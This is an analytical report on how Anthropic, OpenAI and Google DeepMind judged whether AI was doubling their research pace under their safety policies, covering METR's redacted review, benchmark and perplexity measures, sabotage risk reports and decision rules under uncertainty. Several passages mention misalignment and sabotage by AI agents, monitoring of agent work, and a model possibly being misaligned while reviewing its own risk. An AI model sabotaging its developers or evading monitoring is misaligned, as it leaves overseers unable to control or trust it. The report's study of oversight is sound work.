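| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The distinction matters because Anthropic's July policy requires progress to be twice the earlier rate and also twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's progress in October was slightly below the first requirement and further below the second. Cotra nevertheless interprets the report as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold. That interpretation is reasonable if "around twice" is close enough and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of much of the speedup. It is harder to defend if both ratios must reach 2, although METR's range includes that possibility.

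Nobody can observe how fast capabilities would have improved without AI, and Cotra notes that the public version omits METR's evidence for its 80% figure. Most of the public evidence is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Growth in computing power did not speed up, staff said that AI helped them a great deal, and AI use rose over the same months as the pace of improvement.

Cotra's own calculation is a check of this kind. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easiest improvements have already been made. That is near the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's Slack polls, but the figures no longer match if the balance between labour and experiments is different.

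Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI attributes a much smaller share of its acceleration in pretraining to automation, though both companies' agents were active in the same months. Either the companies gain different amounts from AI or they divide the credit differently, and outsiders cannot tell which.

A better test would compare parts of the company. METR had surveys of AI uplift by team and separate efficiency data for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the teams that gained most from AI had also sped up most, without receiving more staff or chips, there would be a much stronger case that AI caused the speedup. Even then, AI might be most useful in young fields where progress would have been fast anyway. Anthropic could reduce that problem by having each team forecast its results before it receives a new model, then comparing the forecasts with the actual results.

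### Help from AI but few discoveries by AI

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions played a much smaller part, though METR saw some signs that they would soon become more important. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

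This fits the records from OpenAI, whose researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models. It also means that the rate of improvement nearly doubled without anything like an automated researcher, so a company that watched only for autonomous discoveries would have missed the acceleration.

AI assistance has limits that autonomous research might not have. If people choose every experiment and interpret every result, their time limits the pace once agents do the rest. The speedup from assistance alone should therefore level off, unless agents also take over choosing experiments. METR expects more autonomous contributions and found no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, so it considers further acceleration a significant risk.

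### Well-defined tasks and other work

METR's judgement covers only well-defined tasks, and METR was less certain how far the acceleration extended to broader, vaguer work. AECI combines benchmarks whose answers testers can check, and developers can most easily train their models on such tasks. Models could start improving twice as fast on these tasks while improving no faster than before at deciding what to study or judging a weak argument.

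A developer might also unintentionally tune its models to the kinds of task in its own index, because its researchers see those scores every week and keep the changes that raise them. An outside benchmark that the company had never used would help reveal this. If scores on it rose as quickly as AECI, tuning would be an unlikely explanation for AECI's rise.

METR points out that AECI can also understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. For example, an agent that goes from finishing 85% of a job's steps to finishing all of them gains little on many tests, but its user no longer has to step in. Ramez Naam found that the length of tasks agents could reliably complete at OpenAI barely grew between June and October, which suggests that AECI may instead overstate progress. Neither point is enough to correct the 1.9 figure, but both are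 reasons to apply it only to the tasks it measures.

### What Anthropic removed and how it defended this

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR writes that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

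The AECI trend is still visible after the redactions, including points for the internal models, so outsiders can refit the lines with other breakpoints, but they have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. Zvi infers that the public argument is only the part METR could show and that a stronger case exists. That may be so, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

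McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic was right to make the redactions but said it was still weighing the costs and benefits. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

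His argument is convincing for the methods themselves, but less so for figures such as the percentage growth in training compute, or each cause's estimated share of the speedup, with the range of opinion inside METR. Outsiders could use these figures to judge the attribution, and a competitor would learn little from them about how to train a model.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

An index of benchmarks constantly needs harder tests, and each company can build its own index. The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would be based partly on perplexity, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure despite the competitive disadvantage.

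Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers look up the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really came next, p₁ to pₙ, and calculate

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model predicted as well as if it had narrowed each token down to four equally likely candidates. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

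How well a model predicts text is a useful sign of its ability, because a model has to follow the mathematics to predict the next line of a proof. Testers can measure perplexity during training, and they need only text that the model has not seen, with no tasks or graders. A company could therefore notice unusually fast progress months before it had a finished model to test on research tasks.

The raw numbers would still be a misleading measure of acceleration, because equal progress brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove shrinks by 10% with every ninefold scaleup. With one such scaleup a year, this part falls from 1.00 to 0.90, then to 0.81 and 0.73. The yearly gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.08 although the pace hasn't changed.

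Assessors can correct for this by estimating how much computing power the old training method would have needed to get the new result. In the example, a fall from 1.00 to 0.81 in one year is equivalent to increasing computing power 81-fold, which is exactly the doubling that Anthropic describes in its policy. Perplexity could measure effective computing power more directly than a benchmark index does.

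Comparing companies is harder, as OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged. One reason is that their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 1 in 2¹⁶⁰. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are about 3 and 4, even though they predicted the text equally well. Measuring error per character would solve this. Companies would also have to use the same text, preferably new writing that an independent body kept secret, because a model predicts a passage better if it has seen it in training.

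Perplexity would not cover the later stages of training, whichever text developers chose. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools and work for days without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If AI mainly sped up that part of the research, the change would show up in an index such as AECI but barely in perplexity. Gains from a method that helped only pretraining would show up first in perplexity. Developers would need both measures for a shared threshold, and a rule for what to do when only one of them is improving twice as fast as before.

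## How developers reached their verdicts, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that a model had not crossed its AI research threshold because the model did too badly on tests. In November 2026, it declared the threshold met because of progress it expected from models it had not yet finished. A week later, OpenAI found that one of its models had reached its High threshold for self-improvement. The table lists the main verdicts from this period.

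| Date | Model or company | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Below AI R&D-4 | Scores on automated tests |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below AI R&D-4 | Judgement, after the model passed some test cut-offs |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4 | Survey of 16 staff |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below Google DeepMind's alert threshold | RE-Bench score |
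| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed | Staff uplift too small to double progress |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models of 15 July | Not crossed | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | Research tests, including debugging |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | No sustained doubling |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met, but uncertain | Model not close to replacing the research staff |
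| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic as a company | Met | Expected models and overall pace |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Research tests |

### When a failed test was enough

The easiest verdict was that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the threshold then in force, AI R&D-4, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Opus 4 narrowly missed Anthropic's cut-off for speeding up a training script, a task that takes a skilled person four to eight hours. An entry-level researcher has to do many such tasks over months and fit them together, so the cut-off was far below AI R&D-4, and even a narrow miss meant that the model had not reached that threshold.

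Six months later, Opus 4.5 easily passed the same cut-off. Anthropic then had to explain why the model still couldn't do the job even though it could do the tasks. It couldn't explain this with scores, so it had to rely more on people's impressions of the model. In the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been crossed. It based its verdict on Opus 4.6 largely on the answers of 16 staff members.

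### The sabotage reports

Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that its judgement was wrong. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. On 10 February 2026, it published the external version of its report on Opus 4.6, along with the finding that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Anthropic thus did much of the work on misalignment risks that a crossing would have required, which made a mistaken verdict less harmful. If there was a one in five chance that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, a company that waited for a definite finding would have had a one in five chance of using a model past the threshold without having examined those risks. A company that always writes the report avoids this, but does some work that the policy probably didn't require.

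The commitment also depends on whether one model clearly outperforms another, which is easier to judge. Assessors can compare the two on the same work even if they can't tell whether either could replace a researcher.

This approach works because a report takes little work to produce. Protecting model weights against state-backed attackers is expensive and slows down everyone who works with them, and few companies would halt training for every model that might have crossed a threshold. But a sabotage report addresses only misalignment, and doesn't make theft harder or give safety researchers more time.

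Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped AI R&D-4 and gave sabotage its own threshold. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic assessed the broader question of how much catastrophic risk its models posed, considering both their capabilities and the measures for containing them. A model past the threshold could pose little risk under strong safeguards, so a finding of low risk doesn't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. For automated research, Anthropic again relied on the survey of 16 staff. METR accepted the conclusion about risk, though mostly on other evidence.

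### Mythos Preview and the fortyfold estimate

By April 2026, Anthropic's threshold concerned the pace of progress, and the main question was whether Claude Mythos Preview could double that pace. Staff estimated that the model made them about 4 times as productive, but Anthropic thought they would need to be roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace.

But the margin depended almost entirely on the figure of 40, and the same survey would have supported the opposite verdict with Kwa's much lower estimate. The benchmark trend since Opus 4.6 added little evidence because it covered only two months. Anthropic may well have been right about Mythos Preview, since staff probably overestimated their uplift, but the wide margin made the verdict look better supported than it was.

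### The August Risk Report

In the August report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July. Its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner. Anthropic attributed the 2025 speedup to other causes but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

That belief matters because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, Anthropic could hardly call such a role implausible. The verdict then depended mainly on whether the acceleration was large enough. METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97, which is below 2, though nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%.

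The report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Yet on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it did much better than Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%.

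Zvi guesses that AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give the model broad general skills. If so, a model could greatly help a company's researchers while AECI hardly moves. The help would show up only later, in the scores of the models those researchers built next. An assessor who looked only at AECI in July would have had little warning of this effect.

In September, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more, but the true speedup could still have been 2 times, so Anthropic couldn't use that estimate alone to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

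### Two findings on consecutive days

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, along with Claude Fable 5.2, which is built on the same model. The next day, it amended the prospectus for its share offering and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

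In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner quotes both documents and compares the prospectus with its earlier versions.

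| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It attributed the finding to expectations rather than observations of current models, so the removal doesn't mean that it had now designated one.

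The card and the prospectus can both be right because one concerns existing models and the other concerns expected progress. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before AI contributed much to research, and have recently gained 27 a year, 1.8 times the old rate. Suppose also that early results from the next models lead the company to expect 33 points over the coming year, 2.2 times the old rate. In that case, no existing model has shown a doubling, but the company expects one. Under the policy, that expectation is enough if the other conditions hold.

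Even so, the card did not make the company's position clear. The forecasts behind the prospectus probably took time to prepare, yet someone who read only the card would have learned that Mythos 5.2 fell short, with no hint that the company was about to declare the threshold met. Anthropic did promise in the card to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration. It could avoid this confusion by giving two verdicts in every system card, one for the model and one for the company.

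The kind of document may also have affected how cautious Anthropic was. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so a company has a strong reason to tell investors about a danger early. A system card creates less of this pressure. But some investors would be glad to hear that a company's models were about to improve twice as fast. These incentives are no reason to think the finding was wrong, but the two documents are not a substitute for the evidence behind it.

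Anthropic added that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications of the finding. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, had said that the company's analysis would follow within weeks. It would cover Anthropic's standing against its policy and new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. Investors therefore learned of the determination from a list of risks before the company published its reasoning. For others to check the finding, Anthropic would need to state by what date it expects the doubling, how probable it thinks that is, and what result would lead it to withdraw the finding.

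### What Anthropic did afterward

The best-known measure, a delay in training a new model, came before the determination. Anthropic disclosed in its 26 October filing that it had recently put off the first stage of training for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft, as Tech Trenches reports. Most news outlets covered the delay only after Amodei wrote about it on 30 November.

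In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the company's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes. He wants AI development to go more slowly, but calls pausing it infeasible and undesirable. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access similar to an employee's.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also begun to check, before training with major new algorithms, whether they were safe and whether people could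 still monitor the resulting models. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

These measures address the harms the threshold is meant to prevent, especially theft and tampering. Only the 14-day wait, which exempts safety, security and alignment work, is aimed directly at the feedback loop.

Making capability researchers wait two weeks to use a new model would slow Anthropic only slightly, and it gives staff time to examine the model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 roughly six weeks apart. At that pace, the researchers would be without the newest model for two of every six weeks. If each model made them 20% more productive than the last, they would do 2 × 1 + 4 × 1.2 = 6.8 units of work in six weeks instead of 7.2, a loss of about 6%. If the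 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to make law applied to every new model, they would never use the newest one for this work.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capability research and which as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check both if they are allowed to publish their findings. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, much longer than six weeks, when it had not found any model past the threshold. So the official verdict seems to have affected Anthropic's pace less than its other concerns did.

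### OpenAI's move from below High to High

OpenAI had judged the GPT-5.6 models to be below High, and in September it reached the same verdict on GPT-6 Astra, partly because of Astra's score on the debugging test. About eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

In its November update on research acceleration, OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, so the finding does not mean that its models can do research without people. OpenAI also reports there that the median researcher surveyed would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. That is a large sacrifice in a company where chips are scarce, and it fits a finding of High better than a much lower one. OpenAI cautions readers not to take its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue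 full recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's verdict concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, an existing model with published test scores, so an outside group with access to the model could repeat some of the tests. Anthropic's verdict is harder to check because it concerns a model that Anthropic has yet to train.

The consequences were probably small. A High rating calls for security controls that OpenAI largely needed anyway, because in September it had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and tightened its controls. The release attracted little notice. Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that it had been "lost in all this", in a month that also included a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

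### Google DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's alert threshold for machine-learning research, based on the model's RE-Bench score.

This kind of test suits Google DeepMind's automation level but not its acceleration level, because no test of a new model can show that people have already used it to speed up progress. To judge the acceleration level, Google DeepMind would have to look at its pace of progress after its researchers had used the model for some months.

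The finding on Gemini 3.1 Pro is also dated, because Google has since released stronger models, including Gemini Neon, which Zvi calls potentially really good. The finding doesn't indicate whether AI was speeding up Google's research by the end of the year.

### Why ruling out became harder

Each kind of evidence lost some of its power to rule out a crossing, for different reasons:

- **Theory:** Estimates of the uplift needed to double progress range from 3.5 to 40 times, and staff at Anthropic now report an uplift within that range.
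- **Set tasks:** Models pass most of the tests that used to show what they couldn't do.
- **Staff estimates:** People who work with AI all day find it harder and harder to imagine the same week without it.
- **Controlled experiments:** Many developers now refuse to work without AI, or hold back the tasks on which it would help them most.
- **Internal records:** Agents do far more work than they did a year ago, but no record shows how fast the company would have improved without them.
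- **Capability trends:** The measured acceleration is now so close to a doubling that its margin of error includes values on both sides.
- **Outside review:** Reviewers get to see more of a company's data, but they can't publish much of what persuaded them.

Some of these methods have improved since 2025, but they fail more often because the companies are closer to their thresholds. For example, if a measurement could be 30% too low, a result of 1.2 times acceleration rules out a doubling, because the true figure is at most about 1.7. A result of 1.9 does not rule it out, because the true figure could be as high as 2.7.

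### Whether the definitions moved

Critics accuse Anthropic of changing its rules as its models approached the thresholds. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the new policy.

The timing looks bad. Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out. In April, it replaced the comparison to progress between 2018 and 2024, and in July it added a further condition. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed its models.

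Anthropic has given a reason for each change. In February, it said it wanted more flexible safeguards and did not want to be obliged to pause alone. In April, it said it was clarifying wording that readers had found unclear, without significantly changing the substance. In July, it said it wanted to exclude cases in which AI only made up for a slowdown. It has also called the policy a living document and has argued since 2023 that rules for AI risk should be open to revision.

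Some of these reasons are good regardless of the timing. AI R&D-4 was a poor warning of runaway progress because a model could reach it without speeding up progress much. Vague definitions also tend to become a problem only when a model nears the threshold, so an honest company would probably discover the flaws at about the same time as a company looking for an excuse to avoid its commitments.

The February change clearly made a crossing harder to declare, since doubling the pace of progress is much harder than automating entry-level work. The April baseline probably did too. Reasoning models had already brought much of the increase needed for a doubling against 2018–2024, but under the April wording Anthropic had to compare its progress with what it would have achieved without much help from AI, and reasoning models would have sped up that progress as well. But in April Anthropic also added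 another way to meet the threshold, which was to have models that could replace the whole research staff.

The July condition made less difference than its timing suggests, because the April wording already required a comparison with progress without AI. By METR's central estimates for October, Anthropic would have fallen short under either version, and by a wider margin under April's.

The November determination is evidence against the harshest form of the charge, that Anthropic rewrote its threshold only to avoid crossing it. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for benchmark scores. But by then, declaring a crossing also had fewer consequences. The original duty to pause was gone, and a crossing mostly committed Anthropic to plans it had already begun. Critics have a stronger case against the weaker consequences than against the wording.

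Other developers have also changed their standards. Google DeepMind narrowed its acceleration level in September 2025. OpenAI has kept its definition of High since April 2025, but it chooses the tests and cut-offs, and it replaced most of its tests during 2026. Changing the tests or cut-offs can make a threshold easier or harder to reach even when its definition stays the same.

For a year after revising a threshold, AI developers could also judge every new model under the old wording, much as companies that change their accounting methods often restate earlier results so that investors can compare the years. Anthropic would then have had to say in August whether its July models could fully automate entry-level research. It had struggled to rule that out for Opus 4.6 in February, and by July the answer might well have been yes.

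## Outside review and rules for deciding under doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether their models have crossed their thresholds. Outsiders can check those decisions only if the company shows them its evidence, and even then they may not be able to tell whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. A company therefore also needs a rule for what to do when no one can tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

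### Who can check a verdict

A company's own staff are the best-informed reviewers but the least independent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well find gaps in a long argument, but it is a poor judge of whether models like it are misaligned, because it may itself be misaligned.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the work. It could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't when Zvi wrote about the report, and he thought it should at least request one next time. METR still reviewed the part on automated research during its eleven weeks at the company.

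According to Scripps News, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back, which gives any reviewer a reason to soften its criticism. Even so, in May METR publicly judged the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response and published an updated review to match, but recommended that readers use the original.

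### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

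METR read both the public and private versions of the report. Its figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company had ruled out a doubling. If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2, it was far from ruling one out. The February staff survey had a similar flaw, and in May METR had asked for finer-grained answers and more leading indicators. Anthropic used leading indicators in August, but it told the public much less about its doubts than it told METR. It could have published its best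 estimate and the probability of a doubling without helping any competitor.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The two conclusions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A company can cross it with models that are not yet very dangerous and still have good reason to prepare for their successors.

METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, Brinsa reports. It could examine Anthropic's scores for Model 2, for example, but could not give the model a new research task to check whether the scores reflected its ability. METR also described the information it received as relatively narrow, according to The Indian Express.

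### What redaction does to a review

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies act against their developers. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR saw far more data but could publish much less of what persuaded it.

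A company will probably show reviewers more if they cannot publish what they see. The reviewers' conclusions are then better informed, but readers have to take more on trust. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR concedes that its assessment doesn't make its evidence transparent and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

A dispute over the size of the speedup illustrates the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, leaving only the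 test scores visible.

METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster doesn't fully refute Ord's argument, because steady growth can still come in a few large steps, one of which may fall just after the breakpoint. The hidden evidence might refute his argument. METR says this evidence made the doubling more credible, but Ord can't examine it and Shlegeris can't cite it against him.

Outsiders can check some of the other objections. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether Anthropic's speedup was real or only reflected how it compared with other companies. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

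It is much harder to check how much of the speedup is due to AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's estimate of about 80% is a subjective judgement based on this kind of evidence, so other careful reviewers might have reached a very different number.

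Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. Even if he is right, Anthropic could have a second group of reviewers study the same data separately from METR and publish its estimate of AI's share without revealing any research methods. If that estimate were also around 80%, readers would have much better reason to believe the figure. If it were 40%, they would see how much the answer depends on who interprets the evidence.

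Zvi wants Congress to see the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge whether Anthropic's reasons justified all the redactions. But more people would know the company's secrets, which is the danger McCandlish describes.

### Self-certification and late warnings

Critics object more broadly that each company writes its own threshold, chooses the tests, announces the result and can change the rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this case in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels before it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete found that the company had not fully defined the fourth level.

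Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did give capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic had published its changes, but it did not need any outsider's approval to make them.

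More recently, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Zvi reproduces a reply by Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as withholding Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. He thinks that delay probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

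Such decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show that its judgments are accurate. A company with excellent intentions can still misjudge its own pace, as Anthropic has told investors it once did.

Outside review can also come too late. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it did in those 113 days what would have taken about seven months at the old pace. Brinsa warns that any oversight would have to happen in the time between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure.

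He also points out that people who track only product launches can miss a model that is already helping to build its successor. METR recorded when most Anthropic employees got access to each unreleased model. If AI companies published those dates, along with a capability score for each model, outsiders could follow the pace of progress without waiting for a launch or a long investigation.

Anthropic's threshold partly avoids the problem of late warnings because the company can act on a forecast, as it did in November. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check an acceleration that has already happened, so they have to trust the company more when it warns earlier.

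### Acting before the answer is clear

In August, OpenAI had to decide how to act under uncertainty when its tests of Astra showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

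Within days of the tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

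OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after that announcement. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, the downside of the precautions would have been some weeks of disrupted work on one model.

Doubts about the pace of AI research usually last longer than doubts about a model's hacking ability. Cybersecurity testers can give a model a well-protected system and see whether it breaks in, but assessors may need several more generations of models to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a doubling of the pace might have to keep its extra safeguards in place for years.

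The choice of rule can change the conclusion drawn from METR's benchmark estimate for October, a ratio of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The rough calculation used earlier gave about a 40% chance that the true ratio was at least 2. The table applies five possible rules to this estimate, ignoring the other conditions in Anthropic's policy.

| Rule | Result with an estimate of 1.9 | Main risk |
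|---|---|---|
| Act only if the whole interval is above 2 | No action, because the interval starts at 1.5 | Missing a crossing (about 40%) |
| Act if the best estimate is at least 2 | No action | Missing a crossing (about 40%) |
| Act unless the whole interval is below 2 | Action, because the interval extends to 2.8 | Acting before a crossing (about 60%) |
| Act if the best estimate reaches an earlier level, such as 1.5 | Action | Acting long before a crossing, or when none will ever happen |
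| Use a test and cut-off fixed in advance | Action with a cut-off of 1.8, but not with one of 2 | Relying on a test that no longer measures the right thing |

Waiting for better data would not help much. Ruling out a value of 2 would require the upper end of the interval around 1.9 to fall from 2.8 to below 2. That would take nearly 60 times as many scores if they stayed as noisy as they are now. Anthropic trains a new model about every six weeks, so the company and its reviewers will have to decide without that precision.

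Acting at an earlier level doesn't remove the uncertainty, because when the true ratio is close to 1.5, assessors will find it as hard to tell whether it has reached 1.5 as they now do with 2. But a mistake at 1.5 does less harm because the company still has time to correct it. OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level.

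The earlier level could also be something easier to measure than the pace of progress. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research by August. If the company had decided in January to tighten its security once Claude reached that share, it would have acted months before METR's assessment. However, the share of work that Claude leads can rise without much effect on progress, so the company might have acted too early.

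Setting the test in advance helps because the analysis involves many choices. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A company could therefore honestly defend a low figure to avoid a crossing or a high one to declare one. Publishing the method before it had the scores would stop it from choosing between them afterward. But the method would need to allow for revisions, since the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 were out of date within about a year.

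### How much certainty each safeguard needs

The best rule also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a crossing does M times as much harm as acting needlessly, and that p is the probability of a crossing. On average, acting does less harm than waiting if

p > 1 ÷ (1 + M)

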